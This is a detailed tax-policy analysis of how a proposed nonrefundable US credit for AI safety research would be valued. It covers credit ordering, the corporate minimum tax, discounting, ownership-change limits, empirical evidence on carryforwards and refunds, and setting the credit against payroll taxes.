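A developer uses older credits before newer ones. Within a single year, the order follows the list in section 38(b), where the research credit is fourth. Congress has added recent credits at the end of that list. If it added a safety credit there, a developer could use that credit only after using all the research credits it had carried forward from earlier years and the research credit it earned in the same year.

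### The corporate minimum tax

The corporate minimum tax changes how much credit the largest companies can use. If 15% of a covered company's adjusted book profit is more than its regular tax, the company also pays the difference. The limit in section 38(c) applies to the sum of the two taxes, so credits can cover about 75% of the total.

Suppose the developer in the table has reported adjusted book profits of $1.2 billion a year for several years. Its minimum tax is $180 million, so it owes $138 million in addition to its regular tax of $42 million. It can now use $135 million of credits, enough for the entire $100 million safety credit. The minimum tax leaves this developer worse off overall but makes the credit more valuable, because there is more tax to offset.

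The special rule for corporations in section 38(c)(6)(E) takes 25% of both taxes together, so the figure to rely on for this developer is $135 million. The Congressional Research Service describes a more generous limit, which applies the 25% only to the regular tax and would let the developer use about $169.5 million.

The minimum tax has its own loss carryforward, based on book losses since 2020, which can cancel up to 80% of a year's adjusted book profit. With enough of these losses, the developer's minimum would fall to 15% of $240 million, or $36 million. This is less than its regular tax, so it would owe no minimum tax, and its credit limit would return to $31.5 million. Developers with huge book losses from revaluing their notes might avoid the minimum tax for years if those losses count, which depends on rules that the Treasury has not finished. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026)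 expected another set of proposed regulations in early 2027 and noted that companies could rely on the existing proposals in the meantime.

### Present value

The present value of a credit is the sum, over all future years, of the tax the company expects it to save, with each year's saving discounted for the delay:

Present value = Σ (expected tax saved in year *t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *t* is the number of years after the company earned the credit and *r* is its annual discount rate.

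The developer that spends $400 million on safety research earns a $100 million credit. If it uses the whole credit in year 5 and discounts at 10%, the credit is worth $100 million ÷ 1.1⁵, or about $62 million. Dividing that by the $400 million of spending gives an effective credit rate of 15.5%, compared with the 25% in the law. If it uses the credit in year 8 and discounts at 12%, the value falls to about $40 million and the effective rate to 10.1%.

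| Year of use | Effective rate at 4.2% | At 10% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 8 | 18.0% | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| 12 | 15.3% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 11.1% | 3.7% | 2.6% |

*Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, by Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, uses the lowest rate in the table. It reduces the value of a tax saving by 4% for each year of delay. That may suit an established company that is sure to use its credits. A loss-making developer can use a credit only if its business succeeds, so the credit shares much of the risk of the company's shares, whose investors expect returns well above 4%. A rate of 10% or 12% is easier to defend, though even that may be low for a young laboratory.

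The company may also never use the credit. If it puts that risk at 30%, the $62 million becomes about $43 million and the effective rate falls from 15.5% to 10.9%. But venture investors often discount at 25% or more because many start-ups fail, so applying the 30% risk on top of such a rate would count some of those failures twice.

### Choosing the right year

If a company already has more credits than it can use, the formula needs a later date than the year in which the company formally uses the safety credit. In this example, a developer earns a $100 million safety credit in a loss-making year and then makes $1 billion a year. It starts with $2.4 billion of stored losses and $60 million of stored research credits, and earns another $40 million of research credits each year. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

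| Year | Limit on all credits | Safety credit used under the ordering rules | Tax saved because the safety credit exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 157.5 | 65.5 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 157.5 | 0 | 68.0 |

In year 3 the developer fills its whole limit with the safety credit, but without it, research credits would have filled the limit and the developer would have paid the same tax. The safety credit saves money only from year 4, when the stored losses have run out and the research credits alone can't fill the limit. At a 10% discount rate, the credit is worth $64.1 million based on the tax savings in the fourth column, rather than the $70.9 million implied by the dates in the third. This makes the effective rate 16.0%.

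For a developer with a backlog of unused credits, the value of a new credit depends on when the backlog clears. If the developer keeps earning research credits faster than it can use them, the backlog never clears, and an additional safety credit only causes some other credit to expire.

AI developers do so much research that they could earn credits faster than they can use them even after they become profitable. If half of the $19.18 billion that OpenAI spent on research in 2025 qualified for the research credit, at the average rate of 8.2%, the company would earn about $790 million of credits a year. It would need about $5 billion of taxable income a year, after deducting past losses, just to use the new credits.

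An existing backlog can take years to use up. SpaceX has $9.7 billion of stored federal losses and $3.6 billion of stored credits. If it now made $5 billion of taxable income every year, and all its losses were the newer kind, it would use up its stored losses in year 3 and its stored credits in year 7. Any research credits it earned in the meantime would further delay the benefit of a safety credit.

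### Funding rounds, listings and mergers

Congress limited a company's use of old losses and credits after a change of ownership. It wanted to stop profitable companies from buying failed ones for their unused tax benefits, but ordinary fundraising can also trigger the limit. Under section 382 of the Internal Revenue Code, an ownership change occurs when shareholders with at least 5% of a company have together increased their stake by more than 50 percentage points within three years. Shareholders below 5% generally count as one shareholder for this test, so a stock market listing can contribute to a change even if no buyer takes a large stake.

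Several moderate funding rounds can have the same effect as a takeover. If a developer sells new investors 20% of the enlarged company three times in three years, those investors together end up with 48.8%, just short of an ownership change. Selling 21% each time gives them 50.7% and triggers the limit. Mergers often trigger it in one step.

After an ownership change, the company can use its old losses against only a limited amount of income each year. The limit is the company's value just before the change multiplied by a long-term interest rate that the IRS publishes. *Rev. Rul. 2026-12* (2026) set that rate at 3.77% for changes in July 2026. Any unused part of the limit is added to the next year's.

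Section 383 of the Internal Revenue Code extends the limit to credits. The company first applies its old losses against the year's income allowance, and can then use old credits up to the tax on the allowance that remains.

Suppose a profitable group buys a laboratory for $2 billion, and the laboratory has just earned a $100 million safety credit. The annual allowance is $75.4 million of income. What happens next depends on the laboratory's losses:

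- With no old losses, the group can use up to $15.8 million of the laboratory's credits a year, and needs seven years to use all $100 million.
- With $1 billion of old losses, the losses take the entire allowance for 13 years. The group starts on the credit in year 14 and finishes in year 20, just before it would expire. Discounted at 10%, the credit is worth about $20 million, an effective rate of 5%.

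The same rule barely affects a developer with a very high valuation. A company valued at $100 billion has an allowance of $3.77 billion of income a year, equivalent to $792 million of credits, and most developers with losses would reach the ordinary limits first. The ownership rules matter most for small laboratories and for those that sell at a low price after a setback.

The allowance also drops to zero, apart from an exception for certain gains, if the company does not continue its old business for two years after the change. A buyer that wants only a laboratory's researchers and soon closes its business could lose the stored credits. If the buyer hires the researchers without acquiring the company, it never gets the credits.

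The limit does not apply to credits that a company earns after a change of ownership. A laboratory that expects to be sold therefore has a reason to delay safety spending until after the sale, unless it can use or sell the credit immediately.

### What happens at expiry

An unused business credit expires after 20 years. If the credit is one of those listed in section 196, the company can deduct the unused amount in the following year, as the Congressional Research Service explains. This partly makes up for the research deductions that the company may have had to give up when it earned the credit.

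If Congress added the safety credit to that list, an expired $100 million credit would become a deduction worth $21 million, provided the company had income by then. Discounted back 21 years at 10% a year, that deduction is worth less than $3 million. A drafter should still add the credit to the list for consistency, but doing so would have almost no effect on the incentive.

A company can also use old credits before they expire by choosing to spread its domestic research costs over several years instead of deducting them immediately. This raises its taxable income now, giving it more tax to offset with the credits. The company keeps the deductions for later, but it has to pay some tax early. On the figures in the first table, it would pay $10.5 million in cash to use $31.5 million of credits that would otherwise expire.

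### What companies have done with stored losses and credits

Any forecast of a frontier developer's profits ten years ahead is mostly guesswork, but tax returns from earlier decades give a starting point for estimating how likely a company is to use the credits it carries forward.

The older studies mostly examine losses. Auerbach and Poterba's 1987 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Tax-loss carryforwards* (2016), found that nearly 15% of a sample of firms had stored losses in 1984. These firms made up only about 3% of the sample by market value, but their losses were "highly persistent", meaning that a company with stored losses in one year was likely to have them in the next.

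Altshuler and Auerbach (1990), in *The Significance of Tax Law Asymmetries*, used tax returns from 1971 to 1982 and counted credits as well as losses. The amount of unused tax benefits rose sharply in the early 1980s. Altshuler and Auerbach did not find that Congress's recent expansion of investment incentives explained the rise. The deep recession at the time may have contributed more, since companies with lower profits have less tax to offset.

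In *Partial Loss Refundability*, Cooper and Knittel (2006) followed tax losses between 1993 and 2003. Companies used about 50% to 60% of them within ten years, including losses used to claim refunds of earlier tax. They never used 25% to 30%, and were still carrying the rest forward. In *The Implications of Tax Asymmetry for U.S. Corporations*, Cooper and Knittel (2010) estimated that delay and non-use together cut the real value of tax losses by about half, with young companies faring worst.

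Companies are likely to take longer to use credits than losses, because credits can only offset the tax that remains after losses are deducted. Pecoraro and colleagues confirm this using confidential tax returns covering research spending from 2012 to 2016. They tracked each year's research credits, counting a credit as used only after the company had used all its older ones. Companies used 97% of the value of their research deductions in the first year, but only 56% of the value of their research credits.

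Companies varied widely around the average. Those above the median in both age and assets used more than three quarters of their credits within five years. Those below both medians (younger than 19 years, with assets under $20 million) used 14% in the first year and about 22% within five. Frontier developers are young but very large, so neither group matches them closely.

A better comparison for OpenAI is with companies that carried forward both losses and credits from the same year. According to Pecoraro and colleagues, these companies used only about 10% of the credits within five years and about 20% before expiry. At that usage rate, a $100 million safety credit would save less than $20 million of tax even before discounting, and its effective rate would be below 5%.

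The estimate is less severe when all companies are included. An earlier version of the study by Pecoraro and colleagues reports that companies had used 56.7% of their research credits by the end of the first year, 61.4% by the second, 68.3% by the fifth and 72.2% by the tenth. They therefore used 36% of the remaining 43.3% in the nine years after the first. At a discount rate of 10%, each dollar of credit carried forward was worth about 27 cents over that period. A safety credit with a 25% rate would then have an effective rate of just under 7%. Many of these credits belonged to profitable companies that had merely reached the annual limit, so a company with large losses should expect less.

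Several features of the data make even these figures somewhat optimistic:

- The sample includes only companies that filed returns in every year from 2010 to 2017, so it leaves out those that failed or started up during that time.
- The researchers observed at most six years of use for any credit and extrapolated the rest.
- They dated each credit by its place in the queue. A company with a backlog may see no reduction in its total tax until years after that date.

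The law has also changed in ways that both raise and lower the value of a credit carried forward. Before 2018, losses could cancel all of a company's income, so it could not use any credits until its losses had run out. The 80% limit now leaves some tax for credits to offset from the first profitable year. But the corporate tax rate has fallen from 35% to 21%, which cuts the credit a company can use per dollar of taxable income from about 26 cents to 16. The limit also makes losses last longer, which keeps taxable income low for longer.

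A developer that expects to earn tens of billions of dollars within a few years could reasonably value its credits above these averages. But the 15.5% rate in the five-year example applies only if the developer earns enough profit to use up its stored losses and credits by year 5, which most companies in a similar tax position did not come close to doing.

Some companies fail to collect tax benefits even when the law offers cash. Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, found that only 37% of eligible companies carried losses back to claim a refund of earlier tax. Small companies were more likely to claim when they had sophisticated tax preparers, which suggests that complexity was part of the reason so few companies claimed. Large AI developers have tax departments to handle this complexity, but a small safety laboratory might not keep track of a credit carried forward through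 several funding rounds.

### Adding interest

In *Law Asymmetries*, Auerbach described two penalties on a company that has to carry a loss forward: the company earns no interest while it waits to use the loss, and the loss may expire. Both penalties also apply to business credits. Congress could remove the first by increasing an unused credit each year, and the second by removing the 20-year limit on carrying credits forward.

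Adding interest at the government's borrowing rate would recover only part of the value a credit loses through delay. If a $100 million credit grew by 4% a year, a developer would have $121.7 million of credit in year 5. Discounted at 10% a year, this is worth $75.5 million today, compared with $62 million without interest. A 30% risk that the developer never uses the credit lowers the value to about $53 million, because neither the credit nor the interest is worth anything to a company that never owes tax.

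Norway's petroleum tax combined interest with a guarantee. From 2002, oil companies could carry losses forward with interest at a rate close to that on government debt. From 2005, a company that left the industry could also ask the state to pay the tax value of its unused losses. A low interest rate compensates companies for waiting much better under such a guarantee, because they can count on eventually getting the money and can borrow against it. In 2022, Norway began paying out the tax value of losses under its special petroleum tax each year instead of having companies carry them forward.

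A US safety credit with interest but no guarantee would need a much higher rate to have the same effect. If a developer discounts at 10% and is certain to use the credit in year 5, the credit would have to grow to $161 million by then to be worth $100 million to the developer today. If the government borrows at 4%, that future tax reduction costs it $132 million in today's money. Paying the developer $100 million in cash now would provide the same incentive for $32 million less.

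## Judging whether delay changes what companies spend

A comparison of present values, such as the one between a cash payment and a credit that earns interest, assumes that companies respond to present value. Some may give a benefit several years away less weight than its present value implies. Others are so short of cash that they value a payment today at more than its face amount. Someone designing a safety credit therefore needs to know why delay would weaken it, because a remedy that helps a start-up with three months of money left may do little for a developer with billions in the bank.

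### Why a later credit might have less effect

A delayed credit has a lower present value, which alone gives a company reason to respond less. In the earlier example, a 25% credit used in year 5 cuts the cost of a safety experiment by only 15.5%, so fewer experiments are worth running. Auerbach and Poterba made a similar calculation for business investment in the 1980s and found that companies with stored losses get a weaker stimulus than taxpaying ones, especially for equipment. Pecoraro and colleagues note that losses also postpone the tax on whatever the investment earns, which partly offsets the weaker stimulus. Safety research usually earns little directly, so this offset is probably small for a safety credit.

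A shortage of cash is a separate reason delay can matter. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, point out that a company cannot easily pledge its knowledge as collateral, which makes research harder than machinery to finance with bank loans. If a company cannot raise the money for a worthwhile project, a credit paid this year covers part of the cost, but a credit it will use in year 5 helps only if someone will lend against it.

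Managers may also ignore benefits that do not soon appear in the company's cash or reported profits. *Investment, Accounting, and the Salience of the Corporate Income Tax* (Edgerton 2012) compared investment tax credits, which raise reported profits, with faster depreciation, which does not. The credits had a larger effect on investment, and discounting did not obviously explain the difference. Some companies even pass up immediate cash, as shown by the low take-up of refunds for losses carried back.

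The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for a company that owes no tax this year.

| Explanation | Developer with abundant cash | Small start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lower present value | Responds to a carryforward, but less than to immediate payment | Responds even less, because it discounts more heavily and may fail before it owes tax |
| Shortage of cash | Treats a refund and a carryforward of equal present value alike | Can do extra work with a refund that it could not otherwise fund |
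| Neglect of later benefits | Hardly responds to a carryforward, even a valuable one | Hardly responds to a carryforward, but may notice a refund |

### Evidence from equipment purchases

The most detailed evidence on delay comes from "bonus depreciation", a temporary rule that let US companies deduct more of the cost of equipment in the year they bought it. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, used the tax returns of more than 120,000 companies to study the rule in 2001–2004 and 2008–2010. They compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, which gain most from faster deductions, with industries that buy short-lived equipment.

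The rule changed the timing of deductions but not their total. A taxpaying company that bought $1 million of computers could normally deduct $200,000 in the first year. A 50% bonus raised that deduction to $600,000, which reduced the company's tax that year by $140,000 at the 35% rate then in force. Its deductions in later years were smaller, so the present value of the gain was only about $20,000. Even so, Zwick and Mahon estimate that the bonus raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% in the first period and 16.9% in the second.

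Almost all of that response came from companies with taxable income. They invested about 3.8% more for each extra cent of present value per dollar of deductions. The estimate for companies without taxable income was close to zero. A second test gave the same result. Companies could deduct small equipment purchases immediately up to an annual limit, and many taxpaying companies spent almost exactly the limit, but loss-making companies did not cluster there.

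Zwick and Mahon compared companies just on either side of the line between profit and loss to test whether loss-making companies responded less because they had worse prospects and less reason to invest. The difference in response appeared within $50,000 of the line, where the companies should otherwise have been similar. Among taxpaying companies with losses carried forward from earlier years, those with large carried-forward losses relative to their income responded about a third as strongly as those with small ones.

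Zwick and Mahon conclude that companies respond only when a tax break brings in cash immediately. Their evidence comes from bonus depreciation, which loses value with delay much faster than a credit does, so OpenAI could sensibly ignore the bonus and still care about a nonrefundable safety credit. If the company in the computer example returned to profit after one year, the bonus would be worth about $10,000 to it, half its value to a taxpaying company. If the company made losses for five years, the bonus would be worth nothing, because by the time it owed tax it could claim the same total deductions under either schedule. A credit carried forward for five years keeps 62% of its value at a 10% discount rate.

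The estimate for loss-making companies is also too imprecise to rule out a response about two-fifths as strong as that of taxpaying companies, which is close to what present value alone would predict for companies with short spells of losses. Still, companies just short of making a profit had good reason to expect taxable income soon, and they too seem to have ignored the incentive. Companies may therefore plausibly neglect later benefits to some extent.

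In the same data, companies with low cash holdings for their size responded more than twice as strongly as those with high holdings (7.2% against 2.8% for each extra cent of present value). Small companies responded about twice as strongly as large ones. But a shortage of cash does not easily explain why loss-making companies did not respond, since a company that finds borrowing expensive should also value lower tax in future years.

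Short-sighted managers could explain it, but managers who ignored the future altogether would not buy equipment that pays off over many years. Zwick and Mahon suggest that managers may think about the investment and its tax treatment separately, and see equipment mainly as a way to cut this year's tax bill. Equipment sellers encourage this view. For example, an equipment-financing company's online calculator measured the tax savings against taking no deduction at all, rather than against the ordinary depreciation schedule.

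### Why Edgerton found a smaller effect

*Investment incentives and corporate tax asymmetries* (Edgerton, 2010) appears to contradict these results. Using a model that included financing constraints and the rules for carrying losses back and forward, Edgerton estimated that the unequal tax treatment of profits and losses made bonus depreciation at most 4% less effective. The estimate in the earlier *Essays on taxation and investment* (Edgerton, 2009) was about 5%. A then-recent decline in cash flow had a larger effect, reducing the incentive's effectiveness by an estimated 24%.

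Edgerton's 4% estimate is an average over all companies, most of which had tax to offset. Suppose loss-making companies would have accounted for 10% of the total response if every company had owed tax. A 4% reduction overall would then mean that their response was 40% weaker. The estimate is therefore compatible with a large effect on individual loss-making companies.

Other differences between the studies matter. Edgerton inferred listed companies' tax positions from their published accounts. This method can misclassify companies because accounting income and taxable income differ so much. Zwick and Mahon could see each company's actual tax position and had almost 200,000 observations of companies in a loss year. Their sample also included many small private companies, which respond more strongly to tax incentives.

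Loss carrybacks may also have softened the effect of losses in Edgerton's data, because they gave some loss-making companies a prompt refund of tax paid in earlier years. US companies generally cannot carry back losses made after 2017, and a developer that has never owed tax has nothing to reclaim. The small average effect in Edgerton's data is therefore weak evidence that delay would not matter to OpenAI.

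### Evidence from refunds for research

Canadian data are more relevant to a safety credit because they concern research and actual refunds. In 2004 Canada let small private companies with taxable income of $200,000 to $500,000 in the previous year earn a refundable 35% credit, instead of the ordinary 20%, on more of their research. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) found that eligible companies increased their total research spending by 17%. The increase was larger among companies that owed no tax and so received the credit as a refund.

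This fits the view that refunds matter, but the reform changed both the rate and the timing of the credit. For a company that owed tax, the immediate benefit on the affected spending rose from 20 cents per dollar to 35. A company that owed none could previously only carry the 20% credit forward, so its immediate benefit rose from nothing to 35 cents. The second company may have responded more because the refund eased a cash shortage, because it had heavily discounted the carryforward, or because its managers had ignored the carryforward.

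Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2014) warned in *Do Tax Credits Affect R&D Expenditures by Small Firms?*, an earlier version of the study, that they could not compare the effects of refunds and carryforwards because most of the sample earned fully refundable credits. About half the observations were of companies with no taxable income. An ideal experiment would give similar loss-making companies the same credit rate and vary only the payment date.

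Newer work allows a rough estimate of how much research is lost when companies use tax breaks late or never. Pecoraro and colleagues found that loss-making companies faced a higher after-tax cost of research than they would if they could use all their deductions and credits immediately. The cost was 14% higher on average for old, large companies and 32% higher for young, small ones. In a study of 14 countries summarised by Rao and Simcoe, a 1% rise in the after-tax cost of research reduced research by about 0.5% at large companies and 1.4% at small ones. Together, these figures imply that delay and non-use cut research by about 6% at the large loss-making companies and by about a third at the small ones.

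These percentages are only a guide to scale. The studies define company size differently, and the price estimates include deductions at the old 35% tax rate. They also measure what companies eventually received, whereas managers had to decide based on what they expected.

The results for small companies should apply fairly well to a new safety laboratory. Suppose it spends $4 million a year and earns a $1 million credit. A prompt refund would pay for another three months of work. A carryforward would not help fund its work until it owed tax, and it might close before then.

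A refund helps a company that is short of cash only if it arrives soon. IPP, a French public policy research institute, describes loss-making companies in France receiving refunds more than a year after the spending, though some may borrow against the claim in the meantime. The C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Canadian think tank, recommends that Canada stop tying refunds to tax filing, because faster payment would make the subsidy worth more and make companies respond more strongly to it.

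### Developers that can raise billions

The leading developers look very different from the companies in these studies. The average company in the Canadian sample had revenue of about $1.2 million, roughly one ten-thousandth of OpenAI's in 2025. Zwick and Mahon's sample included large companies, but their incentive applied to equipment rather than researchers' time. Edgerton's finding about weak cash flow is also hard to apply to OpenAI, whose operations consume large amounts of cash that investors replace.

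There is a good case that such a company does not need a cash refund. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, or almost $120 million a day. A $100 million refund would cover about 20 hours of those losses. Investors who fund losses on that scale can easily fund a safety experiment if the company's leaders want to run it. Chips and experienced researchers may be harder to find than money, and a refund does not increase the supply of either.

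Most of the refunds would also go to companies whose spending responds weakly to them. Pecoraro and colleagues estimate that if the existing research credit became refundable and companies did not change their research, large companies would account for 97% of the cost. They count companies with more than about $20 million of assets as large, so the group includes many well-funded start-ups as well as companies the size of OpenAI. But the largest companies tend to have the best access to finance, so an immediate payment may mainly reward research they would have done anyway.

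A shortage of cash is therefore a poor reason to pay refunds to the leading developers, but they may still respond less strongly to a distant credit than to an immediate one. For example, an experiment might cost $10 million and bring the developer $8 million of benefits, with the rest of its value going to the public. An immediate 25% credit would make the experiment worth running by lowering its cost to $7.5 million, but a delayed credit with an effective rate of 15.5% would lower it only to $8.45 million, leaving the developer with a loss. The result is the same for any developer with enough cash to fund the experiment.

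The next table applies this reasoning to a developer that would spend $400 million on safety research without a credit. It assumes that a 1% fall in the cost of that research raises spending by about 0.5%, the figure for large companies, and that the developer responds fully to the credit's present value.

| When the developer benefits | Effective credit rate | Extra safety research |
|---|---|---|
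| Immediately | 25% | $62 million |
| In year 5, discounted at 10% | 15.5% | $35 million |
| In year 8, discounted at 12% | 10.1% | $22 million |
| At the rate typical of companies that stored both losses and credits | Below 5% | At most about $10 million |

The dollar amounts are uncertain because the 0.5% figure is for research as a whole. A developer might respond more strongly to a credit for safety alone, by moving staff from other projects or relabelling existing work. The share of extra research lost to delay depends less on the strength of the response. Waiting until year 5 removes about 43% of the extra research in the table, and about 49% if the developer responds four times as strongly. A cash-rich company with a long backlog of losses and credits could therefore have little reason to expand its safety work, even if it planned carefully and valued every future dollar correctly.

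The calculation also assumes that the cost of safety research affects how much of it a developer does. If executives set the safety budget on some other basis, such as public pressure or a fixed share of computing power, neither a refund nor a carryforward would change it much, and the government would be paying for research the developer had already planned.

It is harder to assess how much managers neglect later benefits. When a company does not expect to use its credits and writes them down in full, as SpaceX did with its ordinary research credits, a new carryforward adds nothing to its reported profit. A $100 million refund would appear in the accounts, but it would be hardly noticeable beside losses the size of OpenAI's. It might matter more to the head of safety research if the company added the money to the safety budget instead of leaving it in a central account.

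Developers already earn credits under section 41, so their records could show how they treat a delayed benefit. A congressional committee or the Treasury could ask whether developers count those credits when they approve a research project, how much they discount them, and whose budget receives the eventual saving. A developer that leaves its existing carryforwards out of these decisions would probably treat a nonrefundable safety credit the same way.

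## Setting the credit against payroll taxes

A company without profits still owes payroll tax, because that tax depends on the wages it pays. For each employee in 2026, a US employer owes Social Security tax of 6.2% on the first $184,500 of wages, or at most $11,439, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. It also owes Medicare tax of 1.45% on all wages, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Security Wage Base Rising to $184,500 for 2026* (2025). Employees owe similar amounts, which the employer withholds from their pay and sends to the government.

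If a developer could set a safety credit against the employer's share of payroll taxes, it could start saving money the year after it did the research, even if it made no profit. Congress already allows this for the research credit, but only for very young, very small companies.

### The start-up election

Congress created the concession in 2015, in section 41(h) of the Internal Revenue Code. The text, reproduced in San José State University's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2022), sets four conditions:

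- The company has gross receipts of less than $5 million in the tax year.
- It had no receipts in any tax year before the five-year period that ends with that year.
- It is not a tax-exempt organization.
- It has not already made the election for five tax years.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, gives an example in *Controls for the Qualified Small Business Payroll Tax Credit Were Updated* (2026). A company has its first receipts in 2019, takes in $7 million in 2020 and stays below $5 million in each of the next three years. It qualifies for 2023 despite its 2020 receipts, because the $5 million test applies only to the current year's receipts. It doesn't qualify for 2024, whatever its receipts that year, because it had receipts in 2019, before the five-year period ending in 2024.

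Under the regulations that the IRS cites in its *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), receipts include interest and other investment income as well as sales. A laboratory that keeps $125 million of investors' money in the bank at 4% has $5 million of receipts a year before it sells anything, and the five-year period starts when it first earns interest.

Companies under common control count as one taxpayer, so a large developer cannot pass the tests by moving its safety team into a new subsidiary. The members of a group combine their receipts and share a single annual cap in proportion to their research spending. Once any member has made five elections, no other member can make one.

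A company that passes the tests then goes through these steps:

1. It calculates its research credit on Form 6765.
2. On the same form, it chooses how much to set against payroll tax. The maximum is $500,000 or the year's research credit, whichever is smaller. An ordinary corporation can also choose no more than the part of its business credits for that year that it cannot use against income tax.
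3. It attaches the form to its original income tax return and files on time. The IRS's *Qualified small business payroll tax credit for increasing research activities* warns that a company cannot make the election on an amended return.
4. It waits for the next calendar quarter to begin. In an example from the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8974* (2024), a company that files its 2024 return on March 17, 2025 first gets relief on its payroll tax for April to June 2025.
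5. It attaches Form 8974 to its quarterly payroll return. The credit reduces the employer's Social Security tax by up to $250,000 a quarter, and any remainder reduces the employer's Medicare tax.
6. It carries anything left to the next quarter, and can keep doing so indefinitely. The IRS never pays out the balance.

The annual cap was originally $250,000, and the credit could reduce only Social Security tax. A 2021 bill, the *Furthering Our Recovery With American Research & Development Act*, proposed changes to the credit for small businesses as part of a wider expansion. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 doubled the cap to $500,000 for tax years from 2023 and let companies use the credit against Medicare tax.

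### Who could use the same rules for a safety credit

The election covers only the research credit, so Congress would have to create a similar election for a safety credit. Suppose Congress copied the existing rules and adopted ARI's 25% rate.

A new laboratory with 12 researchers on $250,000 each and $1 million of other costs would spend $4 million and earn a $1 million credit. It could elect to use half of that against payroll tax, but its share of payroll tax is about $181,000 a year, so it would need almost three years to use a single year's election. The employer's share is never more than 7.65% of wages, so a 25% credit on wages always exceeds the payroll tax on those wages.

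When the laboratory reaches 33 researchers, its payroll tax is about $500,000 and the cap becomes the tighter limit. If its other costs grow in proportion, it spends $11 million and earns a $2.75 million credit, and it can elect to set 18% of that credit against payroll tax. The laboratory's ordinary research credit would draw on the same payroll tax and the same cap unless Congress gave the safety credit a separate one.

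A company that sells tools for testing AI models might have sales of $1 million in 2026, $2.5 million in 2027, $4.5 million in 2028 and $7 million in 2029. It could make the election for the first three years but not the fourth. It could keep using the amounts it had already elected, but its new credits would become ordinary carryforwards. Near the $5 million threshold, one more sale could cost it $500,000 of prompt relief, which gives it a reason to delay an invoice until January. Even if its sales never reached the threshold, it would lose the election in 2031.

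OpenAI and Anthropic have far too much revenue to qualify. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than 2,600 times the gross receipts limit, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 3,200 times as high as the limit. Raising the limit alone would do little for them, because the $500,000 cap is only half a percent of a $100 million credit.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR pay payroll tax, but the statute doesn't let them set the credit against it. In 2011, however, Congress gave tax-exempt organizations a credit against payroll tax for employing veterans, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2012 OASDI Trustees Report* (2012). An evaluator with 50 staff on $250,000 each owes about $750,000 a year in employer payroll tax, so a similar rule would give it some benefit from a credit that it could never use against income tax.

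### What an offset without a cap could absorb

If Congress dropped both the receipts test and the cap, a large developer could set a substantial credit against its payroll taxes. The table shows the employer payroll tax of several hypothetical developers at 2026 rates, in millions of dollars.

| Staff and pay | Social Security tax | Medicare tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 staff on $600,000 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 40.3 |
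| 5,000 staff on $400,000 | 57.2 | 29.0 | 86.2 |
| 5,000 staff on $600,000 | 57.2 | 43.5 | 100.7 |
| 5,000 staff on $600,000, each with $2 million of stock vesting | 57.2 | 188.5 | 245.7 |

The developer in the third row owes just enough to use the whole $100 million credit from the $400 million example. The Social Security wage ceiling will rise to $192,300 in 2027, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *SSA Bumps Up Social Security Taxable Wage Base For 2027* (2026). For 5,000 staff, that raises the amount of credit the developer can use by about $2.4 million.

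The saving would be spread over several quarters. An employee on $600,000 reaches the Social Security ceiling in April, so the developer owes $57.4 million of payroll tax in the first quarter, $21.6 million in the second and $10.9 million in each of the last two. If it earned the credit in 2026 and filed its return in March 2027, it could save $43.3 million during the rest of 2027 and the remaining $56.7 million in early 2028, at 2026 rates. Discounted at 10% a year, the credit would be worth about $86 million, an effective rate of 21.6%, compared with 15.5% for the same credit used against income tax in year 5.

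Setting the credit against payroll taxes works only if the ordinary research credit doesn't use up those taxes first. On the assumptions used earlier, OpenAI could earn about $790 million of research credits a year, several times the payroll tax of the developer in the third row. If Congress let companies set both credits against payroll tax, it would have to decide which one they use first.

Paying staff in stock can raise the limit sharply. When ordinary share units vest, their value counts as wages for payroll tax. Most of a frontier developer's staff have salaries above the Social Security ceiling, so the stock adds little or no Social Security tax, but the employer owes Medicare tax on all of it. In the last row of the table, $10 billion of vesting stock adds $145 million of tax. A developer whose units vest when it lists its shares could owe that much in one quarter and use up safety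 credits it had carried forward. Its limit could then fall back to a much lower level the following year.

Vesting could also inflate the credit itself. Section 41 of the *Internal Revenue Code* takes its definition of wages from the income tax withholding rules, which cover vested stock. If a safety credit used the same definition, $2 million of stock vesting for a safety researcher would add $500,000 to the developer's credit but only $29,000 to its payroll tax. A higher share price would then increase the credit for the same research. Congress could avoid this by limiting qualifying wages to cash.

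### How much companies use the existing election

TIGTA reports that companies claimed $382 million in payroll credits for 2023 and $381 million for 2024. Each amount is about 1% of what the Joint Committee on Taxation expects the research credit to cost per year, on average, from 2025 to 2029. Companies made the 2024 claims on 12,612 quarterly payroll returns, with an average of about $30,000 per return.

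Doubling the cap seems to have made little difference at first. TIGTA found nearly 2,000 companies that had made the election for 2023 and claimed the credit by December 2024, and only four had credits above $250,000. For a time, the IRS's software wrongly rejected larger claims for that year. At the usual 10% rate of the regular research credit, a company needs more than $2.5 million of qualifying research spending to exceed the old cap, and most companies this young spend less. With a 25% safety credit, it would need just over $1 million.

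These figures show low use but do not give a take-up rate, because TIGTA did not count eligible companies that failed to claim. The payroll returns also do not show how many companies benefited, because one company can file four returns a year and a payroll firm can claim for many clients on a single return.

Some companies probably miss the payroll tax offset because the rules are easy to get wrong. A founder who overlooks the election on the original tax return cannot make it later, and the company must then carry the credit forward until it owes income tax. Zwick's finding that many small companies never claim refunds for their losses suggests that such oversights are common.

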